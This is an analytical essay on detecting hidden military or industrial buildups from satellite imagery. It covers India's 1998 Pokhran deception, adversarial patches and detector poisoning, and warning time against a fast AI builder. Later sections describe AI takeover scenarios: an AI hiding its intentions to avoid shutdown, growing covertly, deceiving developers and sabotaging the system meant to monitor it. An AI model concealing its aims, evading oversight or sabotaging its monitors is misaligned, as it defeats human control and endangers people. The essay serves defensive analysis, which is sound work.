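Language models could help most in working out what new sites are for, by finding ordinary explanations for the many that are harmless. In SMART's main regions, which covered about 4,600 square kilometres, a new large construction site appeared every two days. At a tenth of that rate per square kilometre, about 100 sites would appear across China each day. Checking them all, at four hours of research each, would occupy about 50 analysts. A language model could search permits, company announcements, job advertisements and local news in Chinese, and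 set aside the sites with a well-supported explanation. If it explained 95 of the 100, the analysts could study the remaining five closely.

Such a system might have shortened the 13 months that passed at Yumen before the public search began. A program that routinely assessed the purpose of every new site could have alerted an analyst to a set of large sheds in the desert, or it could have classified them as warehouses. Once the field was public, the same program would have found Chinese media reports suggesting it was a wind farm.

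After the announcement, analysts had to wait about four months for builders to uncover enough silos to show the hatches. A language model might shorten that wait by finding other evidence, such as a purchase order for silo doors in an archive that nobody has had time to translate, but it cannot do so by reading faster.

Intention is harder to detect than physical buildup. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at NGA, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret what an adversary intends, but he offered no test of how well they do it. In autumn 2021 a model could have quickly assembled the signs that Russia was preparing for more than an exercise. But knowledge of the plan to seize Kyiv seems to have come from intercepts and human sources, and a model without that material would have had to guess. Martin's *AI and Expertise* describes intelligence as work that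 decision-makers delegate, which consists of sensing the world and making sense of it. Language models mainly help with the second. They can also translate intercepts so that analysts can use them sooner, but someone still has to collect the intercepts.

The time language models save depends on what analysts are waiting for. Suppose that judging a site takes 100 days, of which analysts spend 20 reading and writing, 10 getting other agencies to agree, and 70 waiting for evidence that reveals the site's purpose. A model that did all the reading and writing instantly would save 20 days. If, in the first week, it also found a record that revealed the purpose, it could save most of the 70 days of waiting. This larger saving requires that the builder left such a record, an agency collected it, and a person checked it before anyone relied on it.

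## India's 1998 nuclear tests and the deception of automated detection

On 11 May 1998 India exploded three nuclear devices underground at Pokhran, a desert test site that American satellites photographed regularly. The US government had no warning. Known sites are usually easier to monitor, but the Indian teams had learned which signs American analysts looked for. Software now does part of the analysts' work, and an opponent can fool it too, sometimes with tricks that would not fool a person.

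### What India learned in 1995

In late 1995 US analysts detected preparations for a test at Pokhran. Declassified documents edited by Burr (2013) show that the analysts found the photographs hard to interpret. Cables at the site seemed to change shape from one image to the next, perhaps because the satellite had photographed them from different angles. The US ambassador, Frank Wisner, showed one of the photographs to the Indian prime minister's principal secretary and warned him that a test would backfire, and India did not go ahead.

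According to Clark's *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (2021), Indian officials learned from such pictures which vehicle and equipment movements had given them away. In 1998, India used both denial, which intelligence services define as hiding the truth, and deception, which they define as creating a false impression.

### Seven weeks of preparation

The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) took office in March 1998, having promised in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state* gives a dated account of what followed. On 20 March the new prime minister, Atal Behari Vajpayee, told his senior weapons scientists to be ready. On 9 April they told him they could test 30 days after a decision. They chose 11 May because the president, who knew nothing of the plan, would be abroad until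 the 10th. An earlier date would have kept one of the scientists away from his daughter's wedding, and people would have noticed.

Army engineers did much of the work at night and returned heavy machines to the same parking places by dawn. They shaped heaps of sand to match the surrounding dunes and replaced the vegetation over buried cables. Clark adds that scientists travelled in small groups under false identities and wore fatigues at the site to look like maintenance soldiers from above. *India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998) reports 20 high-level contacts with the United States in which Indian officials denied any immediate plan to test. Some may have believed this, since even the defence minister had not been told of the plan.

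Build time was short because little work remained. Some of the shafts probably dated from the early 1980s, and a team of 250 had worked on the project for four years, according to The Irish Times' *250-strong scientific team toiled secretly on project for four years*. The engineers sealed the first shaft at 8.30 p.m. on 10 May and the third at 7.30 the next morning.

### What the satellites could have photographed

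Thomson (1998), in *India evaded sypsats?*, tabulated the passes that five American spy satellites made over Pokhran between 6 and 11 May. Thomson calculated the passes from orbital data on public websites. Amateurs had tracked such satellites for decades with little more than binoculars and stopwatches. Three of the five satellites carried optical and infrared cameras, and two carried radar. The five made about a dozen passes a day, usually leaving two gaps of three to nearly eight hours. The test took place in one of these gaps, 1¾ hours after one satellite passed and 2½ hours before the next.

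That timing is weak evidence of planning. Long gaps between satellite passes made up about half of the last four days, so a test at a random moment would have had about an even chance of falling in one. The engineers also could not have done everything between passes. According to Thomson's table, satellites passed six times between the sealing of the first shaft and the sealing of the third, and six more times before the explosions.

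However, a satellite can pass over a site without photographing it. Geospatial World reports that the satellites photographed Pokhran only once every 6 to 24 hours, because Washington was convinced that India had no plans to test.

CIA director George Tenet told lawmakers that India had chosen a season of frequent sandstorms to block the view of optical satellites. The scientists' timetable suggests a simpler reason, that India tested on the earliest practical date. Dust would not have blocked the two radar satellites.

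### When analysts read the images

Press accounts conflict on when anyone noticed the preparations. CBS News' *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?* reports that a satellite recorded clear evidence of them at about midnight in Washington, six hours before the explosions, but none of the analysts responsible for India's nuclear programme were on duty, and they saw the pictures after the test. Thomson's table includes a satellite pass at 12.25 a.m. Washington time, which is consistent with that timing.

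Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998), which draws on The Washington Post, gives a later version. A satellite recorded bulldozers near the site on 8 May. Shortly after 3 a.m. on 11 May, an analyst saw an image of fences being removed, and experienced officers took nearly five hours to arrive and review it. If those are Washington times, the analyst saw the image about three hours before the explosions, and the review began nearly two hours after them.

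On the second account, it took up to three days for anyone to notice the bulldozers, and nearly five more hours before experienced officers began to judge what the image meant. Software that examined each image on arrival could have flagged the bulldozers on 8 May. Whether that flag would have led to a warning depends on how unusual bulldozers were at Pokhran, where similar activity had started and stopped for years.

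### What the official review found

Tenet asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to investigate. His report remains classified, but he described its conclusions to reporters on 2 June 1998, and Best (1998) summarised them for Congress in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*.

Jeremiah found that the agencies collected far more imagery than they could examine, leaving "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". Separate agencies ran the different sensors without enough coordination, and hostile "rogue states" took priority over India.

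He found that officials and analysts had assumed the BJP would behave like a Western party, which might drop a campaign promise once it understood the consequences. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006) describes a CIA paper of 13 April which suggested that no change in nuclear policy was imminent.

Only one analyst had been regularly assigned to the imagery. After the tests, Jeremiah's team put ten analysts on it for about five days, and they could begin to piece together signs that something was happening, though they had the advantage of knowing that the tests had taken place. Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts and people who would argue the contrary case, and giving analysts better tools for searching their data.

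### Concealment or failure to look

Jeremiah was asked how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much an Indian success, and he answered "about equal". Until 8 May, Indian concealment explains most of the lack of warning, since officials said recent images had shown only routine activity. In the last three days before the tests, revealing images existed, but analysts read them late or not at all. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists told Diamond that analysts don't look at every picture, because the system collects many for the archive.

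The causes also reinforced each other. Good concealment weakens each clue, and a confident assumption that no test is coming makes the remaining clues less alarming. Suppose bulldozers are three times as likely to appear before a test as at other times. An analyst who starts with a 20% probability of a test should raise it to 43% on seeing them, which would justify an urgent alert. An analyst who starts at 2% should raise it only to about 6%.

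Clark describes preparations at Chandipur, on India's east coast, that made a minor air-defence missile test look like the test of a longer-range missile. He thinks they drew satellites away from Pokhran, but Jeremiah gave that report little credence.

According to Rediff, the CIA had also recruited no spies with information on India's nuclear intentions. American agencies had missed India's first test in 1974 as well. Richelson finds the reviews of the two failures strikingly similar; the earlier review blamed low priority and poor communication between agencies.

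### Deceiving a program

Returning a bulldozer to its parking place defeats automated change detection as well as it defeats a person, because two daytime images then show no difference. Decoys instead add something false. Ukrainian officials said in 2022 that wooden replicas of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. That is evidence about the army's whole targeting process, in which people may have made the mistake. In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, though, Maven's algorithms helped identify an inflatable tank that the organisers had supplied as the target. An opponent could use a similar decoy to waste a defender's time.

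Some attacks fool only software, such as printed patterns that a computer has designed to lower a detector's confidence score. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested such patterns on an older detector whose workings they knew completely. In digital tests, strips placed around a vehicle worked best, cutting the score by 85.5% on average. Outdoors, a sheet on the roof worked best, cutting the score by roughly 66% to 80%. Training the patterns on simulated weather did not reliably help.

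Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) found a much smaller effect in a stricter experiment, reported in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They limited their patterns to colours that a particular printer could produce and compared each with a control of the same size. Against four detectors, the patterns added at most 2.6 percentage points to the control's success rate. Most of the raw effect came from putting any object on the vehicle. Their outdoor test detected no effect, but its upper limit of 13.3% is too high to rule out the 12.1% they had measured in simulation. In earlier field tests that they review, one team reported success with patterns on and near cars, while another found the attack much harder than previous work had suggested.

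These results concern vehicles seen from low altitude and do not carry over to a factory seen from orbit. Shrestha and colleagues used images with pixels 5.6 centimetres wide, so a 2-metre sheet spanned about 36 pixels. To span that many pixels, a sheet would have to be nearly 11 metres wide in a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, and more than 100 metres wide in Planet's images, which have 3-metre pixels.

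An opponent who could alter the images themselves would avoid the problems of printing, sunlight and distance. Shrestha and colleagues cite an attack that made a program mislabel one chosen class of terrain or object but kept its accuracy on other classes within 2% of normal, so the tampering is hard to notice. But the attacker would first have to break into the satellite link, the archive or the processing system.

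An attacker can poison a detector by slipping misleading examples into its training data. In 2017, researchers at New York University trained a road-sign classifier partly on stop signs that carried a small sticker and the wrong label. The classifier worked normally on signs without the sticker but misread stop signs that had it. Satellite detectors also learn from labelled images, so the same weakness is plausible, but there is no public evidence that anyone has poisoned an intelligence agency's detector.

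### What the defences cost

Defenders can respond to all of these methods. The percentages below are illustrative and assume two sources that each independently find 80% of real sites.

| Defence | What it makes harder | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| More satellites, passing at irregular times | Working in predictable gaps | Four times the images bring four times the false alarms, if the rate per image stays the same |
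| Radar and thermal sensors | Night work, netting and painted decoys | Hours or days of waiting for another pass, and images that are harder to interpret |
| Raising an alarm only if both sources agree | Decoys that fool one sensor | Recall falls from 80% to 64% |
| Raising an alarm if either source does | Hiding from one sensor | Recall rises to 96%, but false alarms nearly double |
| Training detectors on known deceptions | Repeating an old trick | Time to collect examples, and often some accuracy on ordinary images |

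The two rules for combining sources protect against opposite kinds of deception, so a defender has to decide whether missing a real site is worse than raising a false alarm. For warning, it is usually better to let either source trigger a closer look but require both to agree before anyone reports a weapons site. Tampering requires a different check, such as comparing an image with one from another operator, which could expose an alteration if the attacker has not compromised both operators.

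Training a detector on examples of deception helps least against a new method. A detector that has learned to flag covered objects will also flag haystacks and building sites under plastic sheeting, and an opponent can then stop using covers.

### An opponent that outthinks its watchers

India gained a great deal from seeing a few American photographs. An AI more capable than people might not need such help. It could study published detectors, rehearse against copies of them, and predict which sites analysts would dismiss. It might also hide nothing and choose a real factory that makes a harmless product but has a second use, in which case more sensors would produce more evidence for the cover story.

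The main counter-argument is that concealment has to work every time. If each satellite pass independently had a 1% chance of exposing the work at Pokhran, and a dozen satellites passed every day for the 52 days of preparation, the chance of staying hidden would be 0.99^624, or about 0.2%. But the passes may not be independent, because analysts who have accepted that a site is routine may keep accepting it on all 624. A superior opponent would therefore gain most from finding an error that all the sensors and analysts share, so defenders would gain most from sources that fail in different ways.

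Hiding construction also slows it down. If engineers had to stop for an hour around each satellite pass, a dozen passes a day would take up half their working time, and 24 would take up all of it. Working underground avoids the interruptions but produces spoil that they have to put somewhere. Any delay gives observers longer to notice the work.

Camouflage can itself be a sign of activity. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, netting over a shaft at Pokhran might have drawn attention to it if the shaft had stood uncovered for almost two decades. Clark advises analysts to treat a government's assurance that it will not act as a reason to look for signs that it will.

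The evidence supports only part of each side's case. Pokhran shows that people who know they are being watched can hide the final preparations at a known site for several weeks, with help from inattentive observers. The printed-pattern tests show that full knowledge of a detector does not guarantee success outdoors. The claim that a superior AI could predict the blind spots of secret detectors it has never examined is an extrapolation, since it might need trial and error in places where satellites could observe the trials. The claim that the burden of concealment would expose the AI is also an extrapolation. India had to hide seven weeks of work around existing shafts, whereas a new industrial complex would need earthworks, power and deliveries for much longer.

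## Detection time against a superhuman builder

Indian engineers hid their work at Pokhran for seven weeks, which was long enough to finish because little work remained. An AI that could build far faster than people might finish a much larger project in the same time. Forecasts of its speed range from the gradual pace of earlier technologies to output that doubles every week. Whether observers would still get a warning depends on which forecast is right and how much time their own AI could save them.

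### Hidden plans and open construction

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described one way an AI might take control. In his account, the AI first takes over most of the work of improving itself, and its abilities grow explosively. It then secretly plans how to achieve its long-term goals, and may hide its intentions so that its programmers don't shut it down. Once it is capable enough not to need secrecy, it pursues its goals openly.

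These phases describe what the AI reveals, not how fast it builds. Satellites cannot photograph planning. If the AI left all its physical work until it could act openly, observers might identify its first factory within a day and still be too late to stop it. Detection helps only if the AI has to build something visible while people can still interfere.

IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that writing on AI risk has concentrated on rapid takeovers and overlooked patient ones. An AI that doesn't age could plan over spans that people hardly consider, and might prefer to grow slowly and covertly. Analysts should have plenty of time to detect a slow buildup, but if it looked like a successful company expanding over twenty years, they would have little reason to ask what the factories were ultimately for and might never reach a judgement.

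AI 2027, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depicts a buildup that happens openly, so nobody has to discover it. In the worse of its two endings, an AI persuades the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons. The government creates special economic zones where AI directs the construction of factories, and by the end of 2028 the factories make a million robots a month. On its own, the zones' economy would double in about a year, and trade with the rest of the world makes it grow faster.

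In this scenario, everyone can see the factories, but officials misjudge the intentions of the AI that runs them, much as some governments misjudged Russia's in 2022. A committee had earlier considered signs that an AI was deceiving its developers, but the evidence was circumstantial and the committee voted to keep using the system. The scenario identifies a case in which faster image analysis would add no warning, though it is not evidence that events would go this way.

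### Forecasts of industrial growth

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder starts with US government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings it holds. He replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy can make for itself. He then uses a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow.

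Physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Doubling would take 20 months if the economy reinvested only half its output, and closer to two years if it gave up fossil fuels. Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories would have no workers to run them, so most investment replaces worn-out equipment.

The expansion would start slowly, because few robots exist and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Binder expects that at first total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods. Observers could infer from those prices that a boom had begun, but not which of the many new factories was dangerous.

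Binder's estimate assumes no new technology and no superintelligence, so a superhuman builder might beat it. But the estimate is for an entire national economy, and a secret project would start far smaller. It would have to buy whatever it couldn't yet make, and others could notice the orders and deliveries.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) assume that ordinary human engineers and managers stay in charge. They estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months, though it started from a tiny base and most of the robots were for research and marketing. They also studied surges in demand, such as for American tanks in the Second World War and drones in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, annual growth multipliers rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar shock could reduce the doubling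 time for robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots to 10–16 months.

Their figures also show that mass production would be visible. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 10 square kilometres of factory floor, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. It would also require far more precision reducers, the gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb, than the world now makes. Current world output would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year. A builder who bought reducers on that scale would disrupt a small market, and other buyers would notice.

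Much faster growth would require different methods of production. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses an industrial explosion in three phases. AI first directs human workers, then self-replicating machines take over, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. The paper considers the case for output that doubles weekly, the limits that natural resources would impose, and whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world.

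Some living things already reproduce at such speeds. A reader commenting on *The industrial explosion*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days without a worldwide supply chain. The reader suggests that engineered organisms could merge into larger biological robots, which would then build ordinary mines and factories, though nobody has made such organisms. Fruit flies show that rapid reproduction is physically possible, but they aren't evidence that an organism could pour concrete or make chips.

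### Why sceptics expect slower growth

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Organisations have to change how they work, and laws and institutions may have to change too. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious cost of not modernising it.

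Narayanan and Kapoor reject scenarios of sudden takeoff and give no doubling time for the economy. Their reasoning implies a long build time, because a capable AI would still need suppliers, permission and practical experience. Each of those would also give people a chance to notice and intervene. They concede that their thesis may be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor.

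Many of these obstacles apply mainly to builders who follow the rules. A hospital has to satisfy regulators before it changes how it treats patients, but a secret weapons project could ignore them. Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar distinction in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), noting that an attacker can cause harm without first going through slow organisational adoption. Physical limits are harder to evade, because even a builder with no permits must obtain parts and install and test precision machines.

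Binder answers that partial automation would still permit enormous growth. If people had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Slow adoption would delay the boom by a few years but not prevent it. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that if limits on computing and factory construction are both serious, AI has to automate some of the economy before it can improve much further, and the whole process takes decades.

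In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, both camps accept that AI able to do virtually everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it will arrive that soon, because they think developing it would require slow feedback from the real world.

Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That now looks too cautious because, as Binder notes, AI systems have begun to produce original proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics. But these proofs are weak evidence about construction, because proving a theorem doesn't require building anything physical.

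### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose an ordinary builder needs 730 days from the first visible earthworks to a working weapons plant. Observers go through the four delays with and without AI:

| Delay | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an image | 2 days | 2 days |
| Delivery | 1 day | 1 day |
| Noticing | 300 days | 3 days |
| Judging purpose | 60 days | 30 days |
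| **Detection time** | **363 days** | **36 days** |

The 300 days for noticing is shorter than the roughly 13 months that passed at Yumen before the public search for silos began. The reduction to three days assumes that software examines every image soon after it arrives and that someone promptly follows up on its alarms.

With AI, observers have 694 days of warning, compared with 367 without it. The next table shows what happens as the builder gets faster and detection time stays the same.

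| Builder's speed | Build time | Warning without AI | Warning with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 730 days | 367 days | 694 days |
| 2 times faster | 365 days | 2 days | 329 days |
| 5 times faster | 146 days | none | 110 days |
| 10 times faster | 73 days | none | 37 days |
| 20 times faster | 36.5 days | none | half a day |
| 30 times faster | 24 days | none | none |

Here "10 times faster" means the project takes a tenth as long. With AI-assisted analysis, a builder would have to work at about 20 times the ordinary pace, rather than about twice, to leave no warning. A government would also need time to respond, and against a builder ten times faster, its response would have to fit within the 37 days.

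Even a human builder can start production before the slower process identifies the plant. According to Denain and Rivière, Tesla's factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, about a third of the 730 days. At that pace, observers who needed 363 days would have identified the plant four months after trial production began, while observers who needed 36 days would have had nearly seven months of warning.

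A tenfold speed-up is much more demanding. The builder in the example would have to finish in 73 days, while Denain and Rivière think a new factory in China would take six to nine months with no limit on spending. An AI could shorten process design and operator training, perhaps by rehearsing everything in simulation. It would still have to transport and install heavy machines, and nobody has shown that it could do all of this in 73 days.

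### Why judging purpose now dominates

In the example, noticing takes 83% of the detection time without AI, while judging takes 83% with AI, even though the judging time is halved. Further improvements to the other three delays would therefore achieve little. Noticing every site instantly would reduce detection time from 36 days to 33, and warning would disappear once the builder worked at 22 times the ordinary speed. Halving the judging time again would reduce detection time to 21 days, and warning would last until the builder worked at almost 35 times the ordinary speed.

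The 30 days for judging are also the least certain figure. No published test shows that AI can halve the time analysts need to work out what an unfamiliar site is for. If AI speeds up noticing but judging still takes 60 days, detection takes 66 days, and a builder working ten times faster leaves seven days of warning.

Keeping the judging time fixed may be unfair to the observers, because a faster builder also reveals evidence sooner. Silo hatches and cooling equipment appear at a certain stage of construction, not after a certain number of days. If the decisive evidence appears after a fraction *f* of the build time, and observers need *d* days from then to photograph and understand it, then

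warning time = (1 − *f*) × build time − *d*

Suppose *d* is six days. If a builder who finishes in 73 days reveals the decisive evidence 30% of the way through, observers have about 45 days of warning. If the evidence appears 80% of the way through, they have less than nine. In the second case, even perfect analysis could not give them more than 15 days, unless they had evidence from outside the building site, such as intercepted messages.

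### Growth that doubles

The example so far treats the plant as a single project with a completion date. But a robot factory could make machines that build more factories, in which case its capacity would grow throughout the detection period. If capacity doubles every *T* days, then in 36 days it multiplies by

2^(36/*T*)

The table compares this with growth over the 363 days that observers without AI would need.

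| Doubling time | Basis for the rate | Growth in 36 days | Growth in 363 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Binder, roughly, without fossil fuels | 1.03 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | Binder's main estimate | 1.07 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | Humanoid production, from Denain and Rivière | 1.15 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | Chosen for comparison | 2.3 times | 4,400 times |
| 1 week | The rate Forethought discusses | 35 times | Beyond any plausible supply of materials |
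| 2 days | Fruit flies' biomass | 262,000 times | Beyond any plausible supply of materials |

With a detection time of 36 days, observers would find a builder about 7% stronger than when the first sign appeared if it grew at rates based on today's industry, and 35 times stronger if it doubled every week.

The starting size matters as much as the rate. A project that began with 100 robots and doubled weekly would have about 3,500 when observers identified it, which an army could probably still defeat. If it became dangerous only at 1,000 times its original size, it would need about ten doublings, or 70 days, and observers would have 34 days of warning. If it doubled every two days, it would reach that size in 20 days, before observers had identified it. At this threshold, observers with AI would get no warning if the doubling time were below about 3.6 days, and observers without AI would get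 none if it were below about 36 days.

Rapid growth also makes a project easier to notice. A one-hectare site that doubled in area every week would cover 35 hectares after 36 days, and would need steadily more power and raw materials. A builder could divide the growth among many small sites, but would then have to move materials between them.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table applies several changes to the case of a builder ten times faster than normal.

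| Change to the example | Build time | Detection time | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 days | 36 days | 37 days |
| Observers' AI does not speed up judging | 73 days | 66 days | 7 days |
| A backlog of other sites delays judging by 30 days | 73 days | 66 days | 7 days |
| Concealment delays noticing by 52 days | 73 days | 88 days | none |
| The same concealment also halves building speed | 146 days | 88 days | 58 days |
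| Nine-tenths of the work leaves no visible sign | 7 days | 36 days | none |

**Unequal access to AI.** Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available AI trails the most advanced AI by a few months at most. That lag is a small disadvantage against a builder who needs two years, but it could span an entire 73-day project. Observers might have to judge the site with models from before the advance that made the builder so fast.

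A builder's lead in growth can also compound. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than it was at the start. A country that fell behind this way might detect its rival's buildup in time and still lack the means to respond.

**Deception.** In the example, deception delays detection by 52 days, the length of India's preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests. That eliminates the warning if hiding doesn't slow the builder. If hiding halves the speed of work, it adds 73 days to build time but only 52 to detection time, so the builder would do better to work openly. A fast builder therefore has less reason to hide than a slow one, unless it has a disguise that doesn't slow construction, such as a real factory with a second use.

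**Growth amid ordinary construction.** In the boom Binder describes, new factories would appear everywhere, and sites waiting to be judged could pile up as unread satellite images did. If 200 sites appeared each day and analysts could judge only 100, then after a month a new site would wait 30 days for its turn unless someone gave it priority. Analysts could add more AI, but they would need computing power and a reliable way to put the most suspicious sites first.

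The AI Futures Project has proposed limiting this problem by delaying superintelligence until 2040 through an agreement between the United States and China. It describes the plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to one summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still grow by about 85% a year by 2032–33 under the plan, which would double output in 13 to 14 months. That is close to Binder's rate, although Binder measures physical output and warns that GDP can mislead in such an economy.

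Under the plan, this growth would happen only in special economic zones that all participating countries monitor closely. Inspectors inside the zones could check what factories made instead of having to guess from overhead images. Very fast construction outside the zones would itself be suspicious, so analysts would need less additional evidence. The plan depends on governments continuing to cooperate and on builders being unable to hide a forbidden project inside an approved zone.

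**Routes that need little industry.** A builder can shorten build time by using what already exists. Denain and Rivière estimate that converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months, and much of that work happens inside the existing building. Ukraine's drone producers started in small workshops rather than traditional factories, and their output grew to more than two million drones a year. In the table's last row, only seven days of a 73-day project produce visible signs, and no realistic improvement in satellite imagery would restore the lost warning time.

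Existing computing equipment offers another such route. By the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling*, the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power, comparable to what xAI had at the time. Customs officers or suppliers would be more likely than imagery analysts to notice such chips.

### Whether defenders' AI could keep up

One argument for defenders is that governments and companies already control most of the world's satellites, chips and records, while a rogue AI would have to acquire its own. Kapoor and Narayanan offer computer security as a precedent. For years, anyone has been able to download software that finds vulnerabilities on a scale no person could match. Defenders used it to fix weaknesses, and they had an advantage because they could examine their own systems more deeply than an attacker could.

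The analogy fits some kinds of buildup better than others. A government looking for a hidden project on its own territory can inspect buildings, demand electricity records and question suppliers. If the project is in a foreign desert, the builder has deeper access than the government watching it. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that malware upset the balance for a time before defences improved. People could repair their computers after an attack, but defenders might be unable to recover if a builder became impossible to stop.

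Pessimists can add that defenders must adopt their tools through slow institutions, where people still have to check alarms and agree on reports. An AI builder could coordinate thousands of copies of itself without these delays. It could also be the system that the defenders rely on. In the AI 2027 scenario, a superhuman AI helps design the system meant to monitor it and works to sabotage that system. If the same AI ran the construction and analysed the satellite images, it could delay detection for as long as it chose.

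Defenders can reply that this supports using independent systems, including some older models and analysts who examine a sample of images without software. This would slow detection. If a second system and a human review added ten days, detection would take 46 days, which would still leave 27 days against a builder ten times faster.

Both camps in the Asterisk statement want governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion and companies to promptly disclose rapid gains in capability. A report from inside an AI company could arrive before any earthworks begin. It would make analysts more suspicious of unexplained construction and help them know what to search for, much as the discovery at Yumen led analysts to two more silo fields within six weeks. Analysts would take less time both to notice a buildup and to judge it, but this relies on someone inside the company knowing what the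 AI was doing.

Defenders could also agree to investigate abnormally fast construction without first establishing a site's purpose. In the example, someone notices the site six days after the first sign. If its speed alone justified an inspection, inspectors would have up to 67 days before a builder ten times faster finished. They would need a right of entry, or enough power to insist on entry. If thousands of legitimate factories were going up just as fast, speed would no longer distinguish the dangerous one.
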